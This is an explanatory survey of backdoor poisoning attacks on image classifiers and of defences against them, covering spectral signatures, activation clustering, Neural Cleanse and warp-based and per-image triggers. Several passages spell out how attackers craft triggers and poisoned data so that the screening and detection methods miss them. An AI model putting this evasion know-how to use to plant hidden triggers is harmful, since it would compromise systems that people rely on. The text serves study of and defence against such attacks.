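Here δ is the trigger pattern, α is its strength and Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which measures how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to directions in which natural images vary least. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to be similar. If the pattern must also be the same in all three colour channels, the separation is greatest for a checkerboard whose squares are single pixels, alternately lighter and darker.

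The formula does not fully predict what a network will learn. When the team calculated a trigger from the actual covariance of CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 93% of the time if it was the same in all three colour channels, but only 10% of the time if the channels could differ, even though dropping that restriction should in principle allow a greater separation. A trigger in a direction where images vary little therefore works only if the network can also learn the pattern. This may help explain why Truong and colleagues' low-variance trigger did badly in most of their networks.

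Almost all other clean-label attacks failed with the same 20 images and the same limit on pixel changes. Barni and colleagues' stripes succeeded 0.4% of the time, Turner and colleagues' method 0.6%, and the best comparable attack 10%. Twenty images is very few for these attacks, which their designers tested with hundreds. With 500 poisoned images and each attack's published settings, the stripes reached 92.5%. Turner and colleagues' method reached only 23%, less than their own results would suggest. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on randomly altered images, which may have weakened that attack, as it did in Turner and colleagues' tests of the one-corner trigger.

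A single poisoned image was enough for a 74% success rate on CIFAR-10. The attack worked for every target class, with an average success rate of 93%. On 100 classes of larger ImageNet photographs, it needed 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the target class, to reach 84%. It was also less effective on a vision transformer, which is not built from convolutional layers. That model gave the target label to only 36% of triggered images with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 54% with 100.

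An inspector looking for Checkerboard in CIFAR-10 would have to find 20 correctly labelled pictures among the 5,000 in the target class, and the only clue would be a faint texture. Defenders therefore need evidence that is not visible in the pictures.

### Spectral signatures

One place to find such evidence is inside a network trained on the suspect data. The network's activations for a poisoned picture may be unusual even if the picture looks ordinary. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method that uses only the training set and an upper limit on how many images the attacker could have poisoned. It works as follows:

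1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label, and record the activations of a late layer for each. This gives one list of numbers per image.
3. Average these lists and subtract the average from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting lists vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, which measures how far it lies from the average along it.
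6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is one and a half times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, since the defender doesn't know the target, and train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The score of image i is τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)², where rᵢ is its list of activations, r̄ is the average list and v is the direction of greatest variance.

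Suppose the late layer has just two neurons, A and B, and ten images are labelled "aeroplane", eight of them clean and two poisoned. Neuron A responds strongly to the trigger. Neuron B responds to something unrelated, such as how much sky is in the picture. Its activation is 3 for half of the images in each row of the table and 7 for the other half.

| Images | A | B | A minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
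| 4 clean | 1 | 3 or 7 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 clean | 3 | 3 or 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | 12 | 3 or 7 | 8 | 64 |

The average of A is 4 and the average of B is 5. The variance is 16.8 along A and 4 along B, and the two neurons are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variance is A. Each image's score is therefore the square of its value in the fourth column. If the defender assumes at most two images are poisoned, the method removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned images and one clean one.

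If the trigger is much weaker and raises A only to 4.5, the average of A falls to 2.5 and its variance to 1.8, which is less than the variance along B. The method then scores images by B and gives every image a score of 4, so the defender can't tell poisoned images from clean ones.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method is reliable when the average activations of the poisoned and clean images are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² the largest variance of either group's activations in any direction. If the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off separates almost all of the poisoned images from almost all of the clean ones. This requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and nearly 39σ apart when 0.4% is, as with Checkerboard on CIFAR-10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.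 In the table's example, the squared distance is 100 and the condition requires 120, but the method still finds both poisoned images.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a single changed pixel or a small X or L shape. Before screening, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Screening usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and the retrained network gave triggered images the target label about as rarely as a network trained only on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

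The method also removes many clean images. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 must be clean. This didn't hurt clean accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%. The loss might matter more to a developer with rare classes or little data.

The team also tried the method on raw pixels and found that the trigger's signal was too weak to detect. Training amplifies the signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. They then merged cats and dogs into a single target class called "pets" to test whether the added variety would hide the poisoned images. The method still removed all of them.

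### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A trojaned network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons. It recognises the features of a speed-limit sign in the first, and the features of a stop sign plus the trigger in the second. This difference should show in the network's activations.

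The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. For each label, the defender compresses these activations to a few dimensions and uses k-means to split the images into two clusters, assigning each image to the cluster with the nearest centre. In the example above, k-means would put the two strongly triggered images in their own cluster. With the weaker trigger, it would split the ten images by their neuron B activations, leaving one poisoned image in each cluster.

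K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest several tests. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. A silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, should be low for a clean class and high for a poisoned one. The test that takes the most computation is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as "stop sign", they are probably poisoned.

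The method reduces a large dataset to a few groups of suspect images, which a person can then check by looking at a mosaic of each group. In one experiment, the mosaic for a cluster of images labeled as speed-limit signs showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them.

In tests on handwritten digits, US road signs and movie reviews, k-means put poisoned examples in a different cluster from clean ones more than 99% of the time. However, the poisoned examples in these tests were all mislabelled. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

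### When poisoned and clean images do not separate

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label form separate groups in a trained network's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption, where "latent" refers to the network's internal representations.

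The assumption can hold even when poisoned images are correctly labeled. When Qi and colleagues ran Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures still found 94% of the poisoned images, perhaps because that attack makes the network depend so heavily on the trigger. Spectral signatures did much worse against hidden triggers, even though Saha and colleagues told the defender which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images from it. In eight of their ten pairs of classes, those 135 included none of the 100 poisoned images. In the other two, they included 8 and 55.

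Qi and colleagues then asked whether separation is unavoidable when the attacker controls only the data and the victim trains the whole network. They reasoned that the groups separate because the trigger alone decides the label, so the network develops a very strong signal for it and does not use the rest of the image. They designed poisoned data that discourages this by making the network combine the trigger with ordinary features. The activations for poisoned images then lie much closer to those for clean ones.

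They compared two versions of this adaptive attack with six older attacks, each using 150 poisoned images with the target label. One version blends a faint picture into the whole image and the other uses small patches. They tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer detection methods, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn checks whether two groups explain a class's activations better than one, and SPECTRE uses more robust statistics to find the poisoned group.

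Share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images found, from Qi and colleagues:

| Screening method | Six older attacks | Adaptive, blended | Adaptive, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence against the assumption, because it found nearly all the poison from every older attack but almost none from the adaptive ones. After screening with SPECTRE and retraining, the older attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time. The adaptive attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time, compared with 77% and 98% without screening.

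The results for activation clustering are harder to interpret because, with this few poisoned images, it was unreliable even against the older attacks. It found none of the poison in two of them and about a third in three others. These figures are averages over three runs, so 33% probably means that one run found nearly all the poison and the other two found none.

The older attacks also show that removing most of the poisoned images does not necessarily remove most of the danger. Spectral signatures removed 88% of the poisoned images from one attack, leaving about 18, but the retrained network still gave the target label to 72% of triggered pictures. They removed 63% from another attack, and its success rate stayed at 96%.

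The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images, because the network still learned a strong signal for the trigger. Even with fewer, someone who already knew which images were poisoned could draw a boundary that partly separated them from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker with access only to the data could remove this difference. Their attacks also rely on wrong labels. The attacker draws images from all ten classes and gives 150 of them the target label, so about nine in ten of those 150 are mislabeled. A person, or a screen for high loss like the one Turner and colleagues used, might well find images that all four statistical methods missed.

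### Later screening methods against correct labels

The Checkerboard attack uses correctly labeled poisoned images, so checking for wrong labels won't find them. Yang and colleagues report that it also escapes statistical screening. Spectral signatures found none of its 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and removed 15% of the clean ones. SCAn gave the target class a score of 0.48, far below its alarm threshold of about 7.4.

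Two methods from 2025 use other evidence. FLARE combines activations from layers throughout the network, rather than from a single late layer, and looks for dense clusters. It found none of the poisoned images. PoisonSpot, which was designed for clean-label attacks, tracks how each training image affects the network's most sensitive weights and compares this with the effect of trusted images. It found 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones. Flagging the same share of images at random would have found about 75% of the poisoned ones.

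Two earlier methods change the training so that poisoned images stand out. Confusion training (CT) adds trusted images with random labels. This should stop the network from learning the ordinary task but still let it fit the trigger, so that poisoned images have unusually low loss. CT found none of the 20 poisoned images. ASSET instead uses trusted images to push poisoned images towards high loss. It found 25% of the poisoned images but flagged 39% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance.

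Loss during ordinary training did not expose Checkerboard's poisoned images either. Their loss was no lower than that of clean images, and sometimes higher. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest, then trains the network to forget them. It assumes that a network learns poisoned images sooner than clean ones, which is reasonable when a trigger predicts the label perfectly. After ABL, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time, and clean accuracy had fallen by about three points. ESTI, a 2025 method that also separates images by loss, left the success rate at 97%.

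Methods that look for groups have difficulty finding a group of only 20 images, but they did hardly better in the ImageNet test, where poisoned images made up 40% of the target class. Spectral signatures and FLARE again found none, CT found 3.5% and ASSET found 11%. PoisonSpot needed too much memory to run on that dataset. The attack's designers ran all of these tests, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be, although the designers followed the published settings for several of the defences.

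A defender may be able to weaken this attack without finding the poisoned images, by blurring pictures before they are classified. Blurring evens out differences between neighbouring pixels, and the trigger consists only of such differences. When Yang and colleagues blurred pictures strongly, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10% and 13% on the ImageNet classes. An attacker who expects blurring can use a coarser checkerboard and more poisoned images. That version succeeded against the same blurring 51% to 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53% to 56% on the ImageNet classes.

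## How can the trigger and target label be recovered from a trained model?

A defender who has only a trained network and some clean pictures cannot screen the training data, and doesn't know whether the network has a trojan, what the trigger looks like or which label it causes the network to output. There are too many possible patterns to try one by one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a defender can instead work backwards from the network, by searching for a small change that makes it give pictures of every class the same label. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

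The team first looked for signs of a trojan in the weights, and *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) describes one of these attempts. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images should leave each weight at a compromise between the two. If the defender then calculates the loss on clean images alone, the weights that serve the trojan should stand out, because changing them would lower that loss. In a network for handwritten digits, most of the last-layer weights that stood out led to the target label. In a traffic-sign network, they led to several other labels, because that trojan lowered the other labels' scores so that the target label could win without a higher score of its own.

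Trigger inversion avoids this difficulty because the defender needs to know only what change to a picture sets off the trojan, not how the trojan works inside the network.

### A shortcut to one label

Suppose a defender wants a single pattern that makes a network label every road sign "speed limit". If the network has no trojan, the pattern has to override the features of every other kind of sign, so it will probably cover much of the image. If the network has the trojan from the running example, a small yellow sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues describe a trojan as a shortcut from every other class to the target.

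In slightly simplified notation, their idea is

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i), for every other label i

Here t is the target label and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger. δ(t) is the size of the smallest pattern that makes the model classify pictures of all other classes as t, and δ(i) is the same quantity for label i.

The first inequality holds because the trigger, by definition, sends every image to t, so the smallest pattern that does this cannot be larger than the trigger. The second is an assumption, which holds if the attacker chose a small trigger and no other label is easy to reach. A defender who could measure δ for every label would then find one value far below the rest.

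### Searching for the smallest trigger

To estimate δ for a label y, the defender uses the stamping formula from the poisoning attacks, but now treats the mask and the pattern as unknowns:

minimise over m and d: ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ·|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

As before, x is a clean picture, d is the pattern and m is the mask. Unlike training, this search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts one pattern, shared by all the pictures, to fit the network.

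The first term, ℓ(f(x′), y), is the loss on the stamped picture when the label is y, whatever the picture shows. Lowering this term over many clean pictures produces a pattern that makes the model classify them all as y when it is stamped on them.

With the first term alone, the search could succeed by covering the whole picture with a speed-limit sign. The second term prevents this by penalising the size of the mask, measured by its L1 norm |m|, which is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. A solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16, and so does a patch of 32 pixels that are each half covered. The penalty does not depend on the colours in d, so the search can use any colours in the pixels the mask covers.

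Earlier attacks mostly used masks of zeros and ones, for which the norm is the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues allow values in between because an optimiser needs to make small adjustments. It can lower a mask value from 0.6 to 0.5 and measure whether the total falls, which isn't possible when each pixel must be either fully replaced or left unchanged.

The number λ controls how strongly the search penalizes large patterns. If λ is too high, the search returns a tiny pattern that only occasionally makes the network answer y, while a λ that is too low gives a pattern that works but is larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network keeps assigning y to more than 99% of the clean pictures once the pattern is added. They report that detection doesn't depend much on the exact percentage.

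The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available software library, includes a version of the method with similar settings. According to its documentation (*art.defences.transformer.poisoning*), the search starts with λ at 0.001, adjusts it by a factor of 1.5 and runs for at most 1,000 steps. However, the library measures mask size by default with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared mask values, which penalises faint, spread-out patterns less than the L1 norm does. A solid patch of 16 pixels and a faint one that covers 256 pixels at a quarter strength both have an L2 norm of 4, but their L1 norms are 16 and 64. Reproducing the original method therefore requires changing the default.

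The defender repeats the search for every label, so a network with 43 classes yields 43 candidate triggers, whether or not it has a trojan. For an untampered label, the search finds a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that exploits the network's ordinary weaknesses. Finding a working pattern is not evidence of a trojan, so the defender has to compare the candidates' sizes.

### Which label stands out

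The comparison needs a measure of how far one size lies from the others. The usual choice, the standard deviation, has a drawback here, because a very small trigger would itself inflate the standard deviation and make its own size look less unusual. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the median of the trigger sizes over all labels.
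2. Find each label's distance from that median, ignoring the sign.
3. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.4826. The result is the spread.
4. Divide each label's distance by the spread to get its anomaly index.

The constant makes the spread comparable to a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the constant is 1/0.6745, or 1.4826. The statistics language R uses the same constant by default, according to R Documentation's *Median Absolute Deviation*.

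Wang and colleagues flag a label if its anomaly index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. An unusually large trigger means only that the label is hard to reach.

The code for the method comes with an example, a trojaned network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. The program's output gives a median trigger size of 64.47 and a spread of 13.24. The trigger for label 33 has a size of 16.12, so its anomaly index is

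(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

The program flags label 33 and no other. Yao also gives 33 as the target label of the team's trojaned traffic-sign network.

The spread that the program prints as "MAD" already includes the constant. The median distance was about 8.93, and 8.93 × 1.4826 is 13.24. Multiplying by 1.4826 again would give an index of 2.46, and omitting the constant would give 5.41. With the correct spread, the program flags any label in this network whose trigger is smaller than 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38.

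Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a greater than 95% probability of being an outlier. This claim is too strong, because about 2.3% of ordinary values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the median. A network with 43 untampered labels would have about one such label on average, and a network with 1,283 would have about 29. These figures are only a guide, since trigger sizes need not follow a normal distribution, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest treating the threshold of 2 as a rule of thumb that needs testing. Yao later wrote that the threshold might need recalibrating for a different system.

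### Tests on six trojaned networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks. They made four by following BadNets, using a white square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. One network read MNIST digits, one classified the German traffic signs, and two recognised faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. The square covered about 1% of the image, and between 10% and 20% of the training images were poisoned. Every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in three of the networks and by 2.6 points in the PubFig network.

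The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise 2,622 people. Both came from the designers of an attack that builds its trigger differently.

In all six trojaned networks, the label with the smallest trigger had an anomaly index above 3, while the index was always below 2 in the clean versions. In each trojaned network, the true target label had a much smaller trigger than any other label, so the method identified every trojan and its target.

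The main experiments ran the search on the training images, which someone who downloads a model may not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with half of each test set, and again every trojaned network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. For PubFig, half the test set was only 325 photographs of 65 people, about five each, so this is good evidence that the defender doesn't need much data.

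There is much less evidence on false alarms. Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark started from the same clean network, so there were only five clean networks. A method that wrongly flags a third of clean networks would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the five.

The method also flagged labels that the attacker had not touched: one in Trojan Square and 23 of the 1,283 in YouTube Face. It flagged none in the clean version of YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues consider these false flags harmless. They argue that the labels really are easier to reach than others, which is useful to know, and that repairing them as if they had trojans reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable for a defender who wants to repair the network, but an investigator who wants to know whom the attacker planned to impersonate in YouTube Face would start with 24 names. In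 this case, the name with the smallest trigger was the right one.

### Networks with thousands of labels

The method's running time grows with the number of labels. A search took 14.6 seconds per label on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels on one graphics processor. For the larger networks with 2,622 labels, a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds a rough solution within a few steps and that most of the running time goes to refining it. They therefore run the search briefly for every label, stopping once the list of the 100 labels with the smallest triggers is fairly stable. They then run the full search on those 100 labels and on another 100 chosen at random, because the smallest triggers alone would give a misleading estimate of the spread in trigger size.

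On YouTube Face, the early stage took 35 minutes and the full searches took 44, about 1.3 hours in total. The shortened method still flagged the true target, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full method, but it also flagged nine untampered labels.

The team had to use this shortcut on the networks with 2,622 labels, including Trojan Square. The full search there covered only a small part of the labels, so the network's single false flag shouldn't be compared directly with the 23 in YouTube Face.

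### The Trojan Attack

A recovered trigger can look quite different from the one the attacker used. The clearest examples are Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, which come from the attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018). In this attack, the attacker downloads a published network, adds a trojan and uploads the result for others to use. The attacker can change the weights but has none of the original training images.

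In BadNets, the attacker picks a pattern and training teaches the network to respond to it. Liu, Ma and colleagues start from the network and compute a pattern to which it already responds strongly. For a face-recognition network, the attack works as follows:

1. Choose an outline for the trigger, such as a square or a company logo, and a neuron in one of the network's inner layers. The best neuron is the one with the largest total weight, ignoring signs, on its connections from the previous layer. Neurons with weak connections are hard to influence.
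2. Adjust the pixels inside the outline until they drive the chosen neuron's activation as high as possible. In one illustration, a plain logo produced an activation of 0.1 and the adjusted logo produced 10.
3. Make substitutes for the missing training images. Start with the average of many faces from a public dataset, then adjust its pixels until the network identifies it as a particular person with high confidence. Do this for every person the network knows.
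4. Stamp the trigger on a copy of each substitute and give the copy the target label. Then retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on the substitutes and their stamped copies.

The retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label. It also weakens other connections to that label, so that the network doesn't give it to ordinary pictures of other people. Most of the substitute pictures look nothing like the people they stand for, but retraining on them preserves much of the network's ordinary behaviour. In one test, the retrained network classified 71.4% of the original dataset's pictures correctly and gave the target label to 98.5% of those stamped with the trigger.

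Liu, Ma and colleagues had also tried arbitrary logos. These tended to affect many neurons slightly, so retraining had to increase many weights to link the logo to the target label, which reduced accuracy on ordinary images. In another failed attempt, they retrained the network on stamped faces from a different dataset instead of the substitutes. The trigger then worked on 99% of the new faces but only 36% of the original ones.

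In Trojan Square the trigger is a square in the bottom-right corner, and in Trojan Watermark it is text and a symbol. Each covers about 7% of the picture. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 99.9% for Trojan Square and 97.6% for Trojan Watermark. Clean accuracy was 70.8% and 71.4%, about six points below the 77.2% of the untampered network.

### Recovered triggers and true triggers

Trigger sizes in Wang and colleagues, measured by the L1 norm of the mask:

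| Network | Attack | True trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour pictures many of the rest were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the original. The search also penalizes every pixel in the trigger, so it drops those that aren't needed to cause the misclassification.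 In PubFig, the recovered pattern was less than a third the size of the true one.

In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered pattern differed from the attacker's trigger in position and shape, so a defender who searched security-camera footage for it would not find the attacker's watermark. Even so, the recovered patterns made all six networks assign the target label to at least 97.5% of pictures, about as many as the attackers' own triggers did.

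Wang and colleagues also compared how the recovered and true triggers affect neurons inside each network. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active each was on triggered images than on clean ones. The trojan still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero. The top 1% for the recovered trigger and the top 1% for the true trigger shared between 74% and 94% of their neurons in the BadNets networks, but only about a fifth in the Trojan Attack networks.

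The recovered triggers still activated the trojan neurons in the Trojan Attack networks, but less strongly than the true triggers did. In Trojan Square, the average activation of these neurons was 2.1 on clean pictures, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the true one. In the traffic-sign network, the corresponding figures were 43, 270 and 304, so the recovered trigger came close to matching the true one.

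Wang and colleagues think the Trojan Attack disturbs neurons other than the ones it aims at, so that a wide range of patterns can set off the trojan and the search returns the smallest of them. This fits how the attack works, since its retraining connects an inner neuron to the target label without limiting the response to the attacker's own pattern.

The difference between the recovered trigger and the true one can matter when a defender uses the recovered trigger to filter pictures or repair the network. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects a picture if it strongly activates the neurons that the recovered trigger activates. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in each BadNets network, but 4.3% in one Trojan Attack network and 28.5% in the other. Pruning those neurons also works less well on Trojan Attack networks,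 but retraining the network to ignore the recovered trigger cut the true trigger's success rate to below 4% in both.

A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence that a shortcut to some label exists, but much weaker evidence of what the attacker's trigger looked like. It also doesn't prove that there was an attacker, since the 23 untargeted labels in YouTube Face had unusually small recovered triggers too.

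### Larger and more complicated triggers

A plain white square is about the easiest trigger to recover, so Wang and colleagues tried to make the search harder. When they gave every pixel of the square a random colour, the method still detected the trojan in all four BadNets networks. It also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers in the traffic-sign network.

Larger triggers caused more trouble. The traffic-sign pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and the team enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16. The recovered trigger grew with it. The method assumes that the trigger is much smaller than the pattern needed for any other label. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, or about 19% of the picture, this was no longer true, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

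A 14-by-14 square has 196 pixels, far more than the cut-off of about 38 in the worked example. The method can probably detect squares this large only because the network learns to respond to part of the square, so the search can leave out the rest.

The largest trigger the method can detect depends on how hard it is to make the model assign the other labels. In YouTube Face, where a pattern has to make the model classify 1,282 other people as the target, the method detected triggers that covered up to 39% of the picture. In MNIST, with only ten classes, the limit was 18%. Wang and colleagues note that people can spot large triggers more easily, but that an attacker might find one that is both large and inconspicuous. A faint pattern blended into the whole picture could be both, and later inversion methods try to handle such triggers.

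### Trojans on many labels

The outlier test compares a network's labels with each other, so it works only if most of them are clean. An attacker can undermine it by planting a separate trigger for each of many labels. Each extra trojan adds another small recovered trigger, which lowers the median size and raises the spread, so every trojaned label looks less unusual.

In the traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had trojans. The limit was 3 of 10 labels in MNIST, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face. An attacker can exceed these limits in the smaller networks. Those for MNIST, PubFig and traffic signs could all hold a trigger for every label with no loss of accuracy. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than about 16% of labels had trojans.

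In the traffic-sign network, the searches still recovered triggers that looked like the attacker's patterns, and the triggers for the trojaned labels were still smaller than those for the clean ones. A compact coloured square would be suspicious even if the search found one for twenty labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender look at the recovered triggers instead of relying on the anomaly index.

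The defender can also repair every label, without deciding which ones are trojan targets, by training the network to classify pictures correctly when they carry the recovered triggers. When all 43 traffic-sign labels had trojans, this cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can give one label several triggers. The anomaly index should still reveal the target, because any one of the triggers is a small change to an image that makes the model predict that label. But each search returns only one pattern, so a defender who repairs the network against that pattern may leave the other triggers working.

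Wang and colleagues tested this with nine white squares in the traffic-sign network, placed at the corners, edges and centre of the picture. Each succeeded more than 90% of the time. One round of detection and repair dealt with only one. The team then ran the search again on the repaired network, and after three rounds all nine triggers succeeded less than 5% of the time. Three rounds may have been enough because the squares differed only in position, so training against some weakened the rest. The paper reports no test of nine triggers with different designs.

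### Triggers that work only on some classes

The basic method searches for one pattern that works on every class, so it can miss a trojan that affects only one. For example, an attacker can plant a trojan that makes the model classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. This sticker doesn't solve the defender's optimisation problem because it fails on most of the clean pictures. A pattern that works on all of them has to override the ordinary features of the other signs, so it may be as large as the pattern found for a label with no trojan.

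Gu and colleagues' first attacks on digits were of this kind, and their all-to-all attack had no single target label to recover.

Wang and colleagues propose searching for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target labels, using only clean pictures from the source class. A pair with an unusually small trigger is suspicious. This worked on an MNIST network with a trojan for one pair of digits.

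Searching every pair of source and target labels takes far more computation than the basic method. A network with 43 labels has 1,806 pairs. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million, and searching them all would take about nine months on the same processor if each search took as long as it does in the basic method. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search, which would test groups of source classes together, could reduce the extra computation to a factor of log N, where N is the number of labels. If each step halved the group, the factor would be about ten for YouTube Face, and the search would take a little over two days. They left a detailed evaluation to future work.

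## What happens when the trigger is not a small fixed patch?

Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern that makes a network give every picture the same label. An attacker can instead warp the whole picture slightly or compute a new pattern for each picture. Neural Cleanse missed trojans of both kinds, and researchers have since built detectors based on weaker assumptions about the trigger.

### Why a fixed mask cannot describe a warp

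In the stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d, the mask m and the pattern d are the same for every picture. Suppose the trigger moves part of the picture half a pixel to the left. If three neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 20 and 30, the middle one becomes 25. If they have brightness 200, 100 and 50, it becomes 75. No single d reproduces this, because the same pixel gets lighter in one picture, gets darker in the other, and doesn't change in a patch of plain sky.

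The smallest pattern the search finds for the target label may then be about as large as those for untampered labels, which keeps the anomaly index low.

### Image warping

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a small, smooth warp of the picture as the trigger. The attacker lays a 4-by-4 grid of points over the picture, gives each point a random shift, and interpolates between the points to get a shift for every pixel. The attacker generates this warp once and applies it to every triggered picture.

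People find the warp hard to see. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and then showed them 25 traffic signs mixed with altered copies. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

Nguyen and Tran planted a working trojan by warping some of the training images and giving them the target label, but Neural Cleanse detected it. On CIFAR-10, the pattern it recovered was a few scattered points, much smaller than the pattern for the same label in a clean network. They concluded that the network had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself.

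They then added a "noise mode" to the training. About 10% of the training images carry the warp and the target label. Another 20% carry the same warp with random noise added to its shifts, and keep their correct labels. The network has to distinguish the exact warp from similar ones, so the side effects of warping no longer predict the target label.

Neural Cleanse failed to detect the warping attack. Its anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and faces), and on the digits and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for a clean network. The trojaned CIFAR-10 network classified 94.2% of clean pictures correctly, and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them.

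### A different trigger for every picture

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had earlier trained a second network, the generator, to produce a separate trigger for each picture. They trained the generator and the classifier together. In about 10% of the training examples, the picture carried its own trigger and the target label. In another 10%, the picture carried a trigger made for a different picture and kept its correct label. The rest were ordinary pictures.

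Neural Cleanse fails because of the mismatched examples. Without them, a trigger made for one picture also worked on others, and Neural Cleanse flagged the network with an anomaly index of 9.43. With them, the index stayed below 2 on all three datasets tested.

The generator also needs a reason to vary its triggers, so the training loss includes the term

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two pictures, and g(x) and g(x′) are their triggers. The term is large when different pictures get nearly the same trigger. When Nguyen and Tran left it out, the generator gave every picture the same trigger. The same stamped picture was then labeled with both its correct label and the target label, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

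With both parts in place, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was 94.7%. The classifier correctly labeled 88.2% of pictures that carried another picture's trigger, so the triggers were mostly specific to their own pictures.

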